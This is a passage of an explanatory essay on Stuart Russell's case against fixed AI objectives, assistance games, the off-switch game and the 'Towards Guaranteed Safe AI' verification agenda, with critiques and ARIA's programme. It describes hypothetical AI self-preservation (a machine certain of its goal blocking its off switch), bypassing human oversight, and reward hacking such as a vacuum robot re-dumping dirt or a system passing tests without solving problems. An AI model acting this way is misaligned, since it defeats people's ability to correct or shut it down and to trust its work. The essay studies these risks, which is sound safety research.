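# Stuart Russell on guaranteed-safe AI and the danger of fixed objectives

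## What does Russell object to in fixed objectives, and what does he propose instead?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since the mid-2010s that the main danger from advanced AI is machines that pursue a fixed objective people have written down for them. In 2024 he co-authored "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a paper calling for AI systems that developers can prove meet a written mathematical specification of safety. If people cannot write down what they want completely and correctly, it is not obvious how they could write a safety specification that would make such a proof worthwhile.

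Russell is best known in his field for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. Its first edition already had a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded. In 2016 he received a grant for a new research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, to work on an alternative to fixed objectives. He explained that alternative for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Most of the mathematics behind it comes from two 2016 papers he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel.

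### Objectives, rewards and proofs

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and its objective is the outcome it acts to bring about. Researchers often write the objective as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, with a higher total being better. Russell uses backgammon as an example in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter from about 2017. The reward is zero for every move until the game ends, and then a number between −192 and +192. The utility of a mid-game position, which is the total reward a player can expect from there on, is much more complicated because it averages over all the dice rolls still to come. A reward function is therefore a compact way to state a task, but this also means that one mistake in it distorts the agent's estimate of every situation.

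A formal proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions by logical steps, so it guarantees the conclusion only where those assumptions hold. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell explained this with air traffic control. Engineers want to prove that no two aircraft will collide, but the theorem has to cover real aeroplanes as well as a computer program. So they write a cautious description of the aeroplanes, for example that they accelerate only within certain limits. The theorem then holds in the real sky as long as every aeroplane stays within those limits.

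### The case against the standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People give a machine an objective, and it finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner receives a destination and a cost function and searches for the lowest-cost path. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) finds the same approach in neighbouring fields, where control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare. He grants that the standard model has worked very well, including in chess and Go. But medical treatments and households have no rules that define success the way the rules of Go define winning.

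Russell calls the trouble that follows from fixed objectives the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from Russell's textbook. If designers reward a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Russell's favourite real-life example is social media. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that algorithms which maximise clicks will learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that this may be adding to political extremism. This example deserves less weight than he tends to give it, because the support he cites there is a magazine article he co-wrote. The vacuum example doesn't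 need outside evidence, because the robot's behaviour follows directly from the reward.

A more capable machine can make a wrong objective more harmful. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains why. If an objective covers only some of the world's variables, a system that optimises it will often push the rest to extreme values, because any gain in a variable it covers justifies any loss in one it leaves out. For example, a car whose objective covers journey time but not comfort will jolt its passengers by any amount to save a second. A more capable optimiser finds more of these trades. The abstract of Russell's research grant, reproduced in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016), says only that better decision-making "may" lead to worse outcomes when the objective is misaligned, and it lists the relation between misalignment, capability and human loss as a question for the project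 to work out.

People can't count on switching the machine off, because a sufficiently capable machine that is certain of its objective would act in advance to keep them away from the switch. Russell borrows this argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who pointed out in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. In Russell's version, a robot that has to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's dead, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct. If the robot is certain of its objective, a person reaching for the switch gives it no new information about what it ought to do, and being switched off would only stop it from fetching the coffee.

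Russell claims that people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly, and, separately, that a machine should not treat any objective people have written as certain. Someone could accept the first claim and still build machines with fixed objectives, reasoning that a narrow machine with a slightly wrong objective does little damage. Someone who doubts the first claim could still accept the second, because nobody can be sure in a particular case that the written objective is the right one.

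*If We Succeed* treats the standard model of fixed objectives as an extreme special case of Russell's own model, suitable where it is reasonable to suppose that people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly "within the machine's scope of action". This is true of a Go program but not of a general-purpose assistant. Russell's design still allows written instructions. He told Kumar that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, though not conclusive evidence. A robot serving Midas, for example, should have asked whether he really wanted his food, drink and relatives turned to gold.

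### Three principles and a game

*Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly to mean a person's ranking of entire possible futures, including gambles between them. His use of "behaviour" is also broad and includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction.

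The formal version is older than the book. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. That technique has two defects as a way of making machines helpful. A robot that infers its owner's desire for coffee should not itself come to want coffee. And a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot looks on is a poor teacher, since she never shows it where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with both by making the human a player. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and Russell now calls the wider family assistance games. A CIRL game has these parts:

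- a set of world states *s*, a set of actions for the human H, a set for the robot R, and a rule giving the probability of the next state after both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, from which chance draws one, θ, that only the human sees;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, which pays both players the same amount at each step;
- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
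- a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

At each step both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. The robot then updates its probabilities for θ. Because the payoff is common, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, though the game's rules require neither. The paper also proves that the two players can plan optimally together using only the state and the robot's current belief about θ.

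A small example shows how this teaching works. A human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she were working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make ninety more, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make fifty of both, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. In the optimal plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At those boundaries, both choices give a total of 51.

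The robot in this game still has a fixed objective at one level. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", but the robot is uncertain what that reward is. In his January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell wrote more loosely that the "robot isn't given an objective!" The paper's wording is more accurate, and it narrows his objection considerably. He accepts permanently building in the aim of serving people, but objects to machines that are certain about which outcomes people want.

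Much of the theory is still unsolved, and Russell lists several open research problems in *If We Succeed*. People do not reliably act on their preferences, so a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Preferences also differ between people and change over time, and it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them.

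### Why an uncertain machine accepts the off switch

Uncertainty about the objective does not by itself change how a machine behaves. If the machine can never learn more about what people want, it can average over the possible objectives and act on the average as if it were certain. Uncertainty does affect its behaviour when it can get further evidence, such as a person reaching for the off switch.

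Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It does not know U but has a probability distribution over it. It can act at once, which has an expected value of E[U], the average over that distribution. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

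Suppose the human is rational and knows U. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0). For every possible value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averages preserve that ordering, and therefore

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

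In a worked example from *Human Compatible*, a machine is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The machine treats every value between −40 and +60 as equally likely to be what the booking is worth to her.

| The machine's choice | Expected value | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Book the room at once | E[U] | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and let the owner decide | E[max(U, 0)] | 18 |

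The 10 is the midpoint of the range. The 18 comes from a 60 per cent chance that the booking has positive value to her, averaging 30 in those cases, and a 40 per cent chance that she refuses, which gives a value of 0. Asking is therefore worth 8 more than booking. This difference is the expected loss that her veto prevents, since the bookings she would refuse have a 40 per cent chance of arising and an average value of −20.

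The result depends on a link between her decision and U. If she tossed a coin instead, asking would be worth 5, and the machine would do better to book without asking. Asking also loses its advantage when the machine is certain. A machine that is sure the booking is worth 10 gains nothing from asking even a perfectly rational owner. If it expects her to refuse by mistake one time in ten, asking is worth only 9, so it will book without asking. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that is certain of U has a reason to bypass the human unless she is perfectly rational. Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with too little confidence in its estimates produces less value. Even an uncertain machine can have reason to bypass a person who errs often enough.

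### A programme that aimed at theorems

Russell was interested in proof before the 2024 paper. In 2015 Quanta Magazine asked him about his goal of AI "provably aligned" with human values, and he called the phrase "deliberately provocative" because it joined two things that seem incompatible. He hoped to show that a machine that got the basics of human values right could not do great harm, even if it missed some details. A year later, the CIRL paper ended by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

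Russell describes the plan most clearly in his January 2017 slides. Researchers should define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. They should then try to prove the "desired theorem", that the human is provably better off with the robot, and afterwards move the framework step by step towards reality. The assistance game is his candidate for F. If the theorem holds, it reverses the Midas argument, because greater capability works in people's favour. Russell writes "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" in his lecture slides of September 2020, which TU Wien keeps online.

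Russell's theorems so far are more modest than the slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019) suggest. The slides state "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" without conditions. *If We Succeed* gives the corresponding result with conditions on the robot's prior, including which human reward functions it treats as possible, and concludes that the robot's value to people is "nonnegative", which would also be true of a machine that never did anything.

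In the chapter "Provably Beneficial AI" of *Human Compatible*, Russell sketches the sort of theorem he would like to have. It would show that a machine with specified components, connections and ways of learning will very probably behave in a way that is close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same capabilities could achieve. The theorem would have to hold however intelligent the components became. Russell says such a proof is a long way off for really intelligent machines in the real world, and he warns about axioms: "If they aren't true, you've proved something about an imaginary world." An engineer can treat a steel beam as perfectly rigid if the real one bends only a little. But in cryptography, attackers have got round proofs of security by exploiting physical features that the proofs left out.

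All of these theorems concern benefit to people, which is different from proving that a machine will stay within set limits. Russell (2017), in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, listed "constraints on a smart system" and "value alignment" as separate routes to good AI, and his own work was on alignment. In the book chapter from about the same time, he was scornful of provably enforceable restrictions on behaviour and compared devising them to writing "loophole-free tax law" for superintelligent tax evaders. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", in which a verifier checks a system against a safety specification using a mathematical model of the world, appears much closer to such restrictions than to the assistance game.

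## What does "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" require people to specify?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has seventeen authors. It credits David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse with leading the drafting and lists Russell as one of six core authors, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Christian Szegedy and Steve Omohundro, whose argument about off switches Russell had borrowed. According to the acknowledgements, the paper began at the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered how similar their research agendas were. The introduction names Russell's "Provably beneficial artificial intelligence" (2022) as one of seven central examples of the approach.

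The paper is a joint position, though, and its authors differ about how to build the components, as co-author Nora Ammann explained in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. A sentence in the paper is therefore only weak evidence of what Russell himself thinks. The paper first appeared in May 2024, and its third and latest version is dated 8 July 2024.

### World model, specification and verifier

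The authors want developers of dangerous systems to show that those systems are safe, and they doubt that testing can show it. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe (GS) AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact it should err on the side of caution.
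- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It should reflect how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier is the procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. It may produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as computing power grows.

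An appendix defines this formally. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions based on everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible set. For a delivery robot, ψ might be the probability that it gets through a day without hitting anyone, and the permissible set might be any value of at least 0.999999. People have to choose both ψ and the threshold.

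"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks both world models and verifiers by level. At the lowest world-model level, developers have no explicit model, and their assumptions are implicit in the training data. Higher levels use black-box simulators, then causal models fully audited by human experts, then models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no guarantee, through ordinary tests and automated attacks to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. According to the paper, strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least quantify what it has not yet covered.

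People are the hardest thing to model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. It suggests that the world model instead list a set of things a person might do, without predicting which one they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. For example, a car's model could allow a pedestrian to step in any direction at any speed up to a sprint. But a wide enough set rules out most useful actions, because a car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do can hardly drive down a busy street.

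A footnote shows how much the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If developers prove that a system meets its specification for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.37. Raising it to 0.99 for the same n requires an ε of about 0.00001.

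The formula gives a lower bound, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a violation. But somebody has to estimate ε, and a proof within the model can't provide the estimate. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also predicts that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. The paper presents this as a problem for testing, but it is equally a reason to doubt that ε stays small. In response, the paper proposes monitoring the system while it runs, switching to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model, and approving the system only for limited periods.

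### From a few properties to everything people want

The levels for safety specifications bear most directly on Russell's claim that people can't write down what they want completely and correctly.

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The verdict of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
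| 4 | Statements in logic that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal statements that AI puts together from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It treats membership of the GS AI family as partly a matter of degree, and borderline approaches may qualify depending on their details. Level 3 on the paper's scale of specifications is the first that uses a formal language. Only level 7 requires people to write down everything they want, and the definition does not require level 7. Several of the paper's examples are at level 3, including computers that nobody can log in to without the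 right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Engineers already write specifications of this kind for robots, drones and medical device software.

A specification can also express requirements that a reward function usually can't, such as that a system make an accident no more likely than if it had done nothing. It must also be bounded, meaning that it should be possible to satisfy it completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A robot that has to keep its collision risk below one in a million gains nothing under the specification by reducing the risk further. With an unbounded reward function, such as one that gives a point for every paperclip, a factory always has a reason to make another. Bounding the specification addresses part of Russell's complaint that optimisers push whatever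 their objective leaves out to extreme values.

An upper limit on the objective doesn't by itself remove a machine's incentive to do more. The probability that the coffee arrives can't exceed 1, but a machine that maximises this probability can always guard the coffee a little more closely. The incentive goes away only if people also decide how much is enough, as they do when they choose the permissible set.

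Developers need not commit to a single specification. They can use several at once or a probability distribution over candidates, and they can learn specifications from data. This leaves room in GS AI for the uncertainty that Russell asks for, but the uncertainty would be in the specification that the verifier uses, and the system under test could still be certain of its own objective.

### Harm, proxies and learned rewards

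Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications for general-purpose systems are hard to write. One example is the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

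The paper's other appendix tries to define harm anyway. It gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and every situation a default utility, which is what someone could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that leaves the patient at 0.4, when another drug would have led to 0.7. If the default is 0.6, the doctor has harmed the patient, but if it is 0.3 because the disease usually kills, the same prescription does no harm. The definition is precise, but people have to supply the utilities and defaults. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls it a starting point and admits that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

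Developers could use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure. But proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Complaints to a hospital may track harm to patients quite well until a system starts trying to reduce complaints, because discouraging people from complaining then works as well as treating them better. The paper concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the system it governs is a strong planner.

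Goodhart's law applies even when the specification only sets limits. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann said that people would first specify what they really don't want to happen and get guarantees against it. A powerful optimiser would then look for the best way to do a task, such as balancing a power grid, within those limits. Once the system meets the specification, it has nothing more to gain from it, but it keeps optimising for the task. An optimiser told to cut costs will take any saving the limits allow, including ones people would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

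Learning the specification from human behaviour has its own problems. Even an infinite amount of most kinds of data wouldn't identify a single reward function. A robot that watches someone take the stairs every day can't tell whether she likes exercise or dislikes lifts, and the two explanations imply different choices in a building that has only a lift and an escalator. The results also depend heavily on assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and the learned reward model is usually too opaque to audit. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that most approaches to AI safety need some formal specification, so GS AI is no worse off than its rivals. That is a fair reply to advocates of other methods, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the specification.

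### The assistance game as a specification

The paper also offers Russell's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a strategy for creating specifications. CIRL is a game in which the human and the AI share a payoff that only the human knows. Developers would verify that the AI system has certain properties within the game. According to the paper, a natural choice is to require that the AI be provably beneficial to the human.

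Somebody has to define an unacceptable outcome for the delivery robot's specification, but in the game nobody has to state θ, the parameter that fixes what the human wants. A specification for the game could require only that the human's expected payoff be at least as high with the machine as without it, which resembles the theorem Russell has wanted since 2017.

Much of the difficulty then moves to the world model, which now needs assumptions about how the owner's behaviour reflects her preferences. If the model assumes she reads every request before approving it, but she actually clicks "yes" to everything, a theorem that holds in the game won't hold in her house. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" mentions this dependence and adds that many of the problems of reward learning also apply to CIRL. It gives the idea one paragraph, with no worked example or proof.

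### Dickson's objection

Three months after the paper came out, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules and symbols, and the real world is not such a system. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proof did not cover the landing or what would happen if a transistor broke. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software verification would leave about four fifths of that risk.

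He thinks the gap is much wider for the threats that worry people most. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single very simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of it to start from. And a customer who has a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily check that the proof describes the machine they actually have.

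A reader replied that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the paper proposes narrower checks, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. Each of them has some support in the paper, which describes that check but also a "bioengineering agent" that verifies that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the bioengineering agent but weak against the narrow check, because comparing a sequence with a list requires hardly any modelling of biology. How good the world model has to be therefore depends on how much the specification covers.

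In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro, one of the paper's core authors, agreed with most of the specific points but concluded that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. He compared this to bridge building, where engineers have precise design rules and know where they apply, and bridges that follow them very rarely fall. A program that checks mathematical proofs, such as Lean, could certify that an AI-designed bridge obeys every rule. He expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and he wanted to use it first on infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on.

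The bridge comparison doesn't fully support Omohundro's argument. The certificate would show that the design follows the rules, but people are confident that such bridges stay up because of long experience with bridges, including ones that collapsed. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for an AI system that talks to millions of people. Another participant in the same discussion gave an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program does what she wants, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, she would first have to describe every way the rest of the internet can break.

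Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Finally, they argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker than the others, because humans might be unable to audit the dangerous system's model.

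### Cheaper proofs

Omohundro's forecast has held up. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of open problems in research mathematics. This matters most for the verifier. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* said that proving even simple properties of software was very burdensome because it took highly specialised labour. Ammann, now a programme director at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes the same bottleneck in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She recalls a US military research programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Writing proofs had always scaled badly to larger systems, but AI can now take over much of that work.

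People don't have to trust the AI that writes the proof, because a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that an AI system can learn to pass tests without solving the problem, but that a trusted kernel is much harder to fool because the system has to prove that its code is correct in all cases.

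The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement is the one people needed or whether the world model is true. If a specification for a hospital system leaves out complaints, a better theorem prover will just prove faster that the system meets the incomplete specification. Dickson predicted this problem in 2024. He accepted that AI would help with proving but thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann, writing from inside the programme, now similarly says that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up.

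*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expects AI to help with specifications by suggesting them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. This could be very useful, since people are often better at judging a concrete case than at writing a general rule. People would still have to decide which candidate gives the right answer in each case. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. One of his results is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which implies that no known method solves every case quickly. This doesn't rule out Omohundro's approach, because engineers who design a system for verification can try to avoid the hard cases.

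### Where ARIA's programme stands

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led from the start, is the largest test of these ideas so far. In 2024 it planned to demonstrate frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had dropped an £18 million competition for a team to develop specialised AI, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills. It moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof.

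Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. She has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now technical adviser. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Specifications for software security are among the easier ones to write, and most of these projects don't need a model of human behaviour. Another strand of the programme covers how to gather people's preferences and combine them into specifications that the public would accept. Ammann lists this among the programme's open challenges. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

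## What does Russell himself say should be proved?

In talks and interviews since 2023, Russell has asked for several different proofs: that people will be happy with what a machine does, that a machine will never cross certain lines, and that a piece of software is safe to run. He brought most of these proposals together in July 2024 in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a short talk at a meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI. He didn't mention "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" in the talk, though the paper's latest version dates from the same month.

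### Safe by construction

Russell was already unhappy with how companies were building AI. Large language models, such as ChatGPT, learn to produce language from huge amounts of text. In May 2023, CNN (2023) reported his view that nobody can tell whether these models are safe, because nobody understands how they work. He wanted researchers to rebuild AI on a different foundation. Soon after the Bletchley summit that November, he gave a podcast interview whose title sums up his advice, London Futurists' *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*.

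People who try to make AI safe start with an already trained system, test it, and correct the problems they find. In the 2024 talk, Russell called this hopeless and compared it to having to make whatever is inside an alien spaceship safe after it lands on Earth. To make safe AI, by contrast, engineers would use only designs whose behaviour they can work out beforehand. If they did this properly, he said, "we don't have to do any testing". He wants the field to become more like aviation and nuclear power, but those industries test a great deal as well as calculating, so the comparison doesn't support his claim that testing would be unnecessary.

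He also told an invented history of aviation, in which companies breed ever larger birds until they can carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in every test they eat their passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress to abolish the rules. Russell used the story to argue that if AI companies can't make confident statements about the safety of their systems, the fault lies with the technology they chose, not the regulation. This is a good answer to companies that say they can't comply. But real aviation had a working aeroplane to regulate, and Russell admitted that his own alternative to ChatGPT was "still some distance away".

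### A problem whose solution people would welcome

Russell said he had spent more than a decade looking for a mathematically defined problem where people are guaranteed to be happy with a machine's solution, no matter how well the machine solves it. A design that is safe only while the machine is mediocre does not meet this condition. Neither does optimising a fixed objective, because a machine told to prevent climate change could do so by getting rid of people.

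Russell thinks that training machines to imitate people has made matters worse. People's goals explain much of what they say and write, so a system that learns to imitate them is likely to acquire similar goals. In *Safe AI*, slides from about May 2023, he distinguishes two kinds of goal. Some depend on who has them, such as drinking coffee or ruling the universe, and a machine that copies one of these will seek coffee or power for itself. Others are the same for everybody, such as painting a wall. A machine that copies one of these may look helpful, but it is pursuing a fixed objective and so has the Midas problem. Russell's evidence in the talk was that chatbots had tried to persuade people to marry them. This is weak evidence, because a system that merely imitates a lovesick person would write the same words.

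Russell's answer is the assistance game. He expects a machine that solves this game to accept the off switch and to be "minimally invasive", changing only the parts of the world that it is sure people want changed and leaving the rest alone as far as possible. He said that "under certain assumptions we can prove" that people will be happy with the solution.

Russell acknowledged that the proof still leaves much out. The original theory assumes that both players can see everything, and his colleagues were working on versions where they can't. Russell said that a machine in these versions has no reason to hide its mistakes. Pushing a mess under the bed, for example, wouldn't raise its payoff, which depends on the real state of the room. But other failures do occur that are absent when both players see everything. He also expects that many machines playing the game would cooperate and not get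 in each other's way, but he called this a "folk theorem" that nobody had yet formulated or proved.

In February 2025 Russell gave a talk at Oxford on provably beneficial AI. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he asked whether a machine should serve the preferences of its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted combination. He also asked how much weight future generations should get, and whether a machine should respect preferences that other people have manipulated for their own benefit. A theorem about one human with one payoff can be proved without answering these questions, but proving one about a machine that serves a whole society would require an answer to each of them.

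### Assistance in Minecraft

Researchers have made more progress on getting machines to play the game. In the 2024 talk, Russell reported that an assistant could now help someone in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. As the player starts to build, the assistant works out what the player is making and joins in. Russell said it was doing "quite well". *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a system of this kind and credits Fern and colleagues with introducing assistance games.

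The game has the same structure as CIRL but is far larger. In the paperclip example, the human's goal θ was a single number between 0 and 1, but *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If they were all equally likely, an assistant that could only ask yes-or-no questions would need more than 1,300 of them to identify the right goal, so the assistant has to learn most of what it needs by watching the player build. It also has to approximate, because it couldn't store a separate probability for every goal when the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

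To do this, the researchers combined methods from game-playing programs with models of human behaviour and earlier work on training machines to collaborate. Their work answers a practical doubt about Russell's programme, that assistance games might be solvable only in toy examples. It provides much less support for guarantees. Russell's "desired theorem" assumes that the robot solves the game arbitrarily well, and a program that has learned to play a huge game well doesn't come with a proof that it plays optimally. Mistakes in Minecraft are also easy to fix, because a player can remove a block the assistant misplaced.

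### Well-founded AI

In the 2024 talk, Russell also proposes building AI from parts that people understand, combined in ways they understand, so that they can analyse the whole as they would a nuclear power station. He calls such AI well-founded. He has worked on this since 2022 with a fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. In Schmidt Sciences' 2023 interview *Community Perspective*, he said that people should be able to understand rigorously what such a system knows, what it wants and what it will do.

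His preferred tool is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes down how the data might have come about, including the parts that depend on chance. The computer then works backwards from the actual data to the likely causes. Russell's 2023 slides give an example about fake accounts on a website:

- There are typically about a thousand people, of whom about 95 per cent are honest.
- An honest person has one login, while a dishonest person typically has about a hundred.
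- If two logins trade with each other and have the same owner, one recommends the other with a probability of 0.99.
- If they have different owners, the probability depends on whether those owners are honest.

Suppose two logins have traded with each other, and the computer so far gives a 1 per cent chance that they share an owner. Suppose logins with different owners recommend each other only a tenth of the time. If one of the two recommends the other, the chance of a shared owner rises to about 9 per cent. If the second login then recommends the first, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. An engineer can trace this conclusion back to the lines of the program that produced it, which nobody can do with the billions of learned numbers in a large language model. The program can still be wrong. If fraudsters stop recommending their own logins, the figure of 0.99 becomes false, but the engineer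 knows which line to change.

Well-founded design is meant to let engineers derive the properties of a whole system from those of its parts. It doesn't by itself prove that the system is safe, and somebody still has to decide which properties matter. Russell's project set out to combine probabilistic programming, formal verification and a theory of how to build agents from components. He is working on it with Alvin Cheung and Sanjit Seshia, another core author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI".

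The published results are some way from that goal. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* lists five papers from 2023 and 2024, none of which is about a general-purpose system with a safety proof. One improves an inference method for probabilistic programs, which is central to the plan. Another looks for signs that a chess-playing neural network, the sort of black box the project hopes to replace, considers future moves. The other three are about generating programs, coordination between agents and the theory of reinforcement learning.

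### Formal oracles

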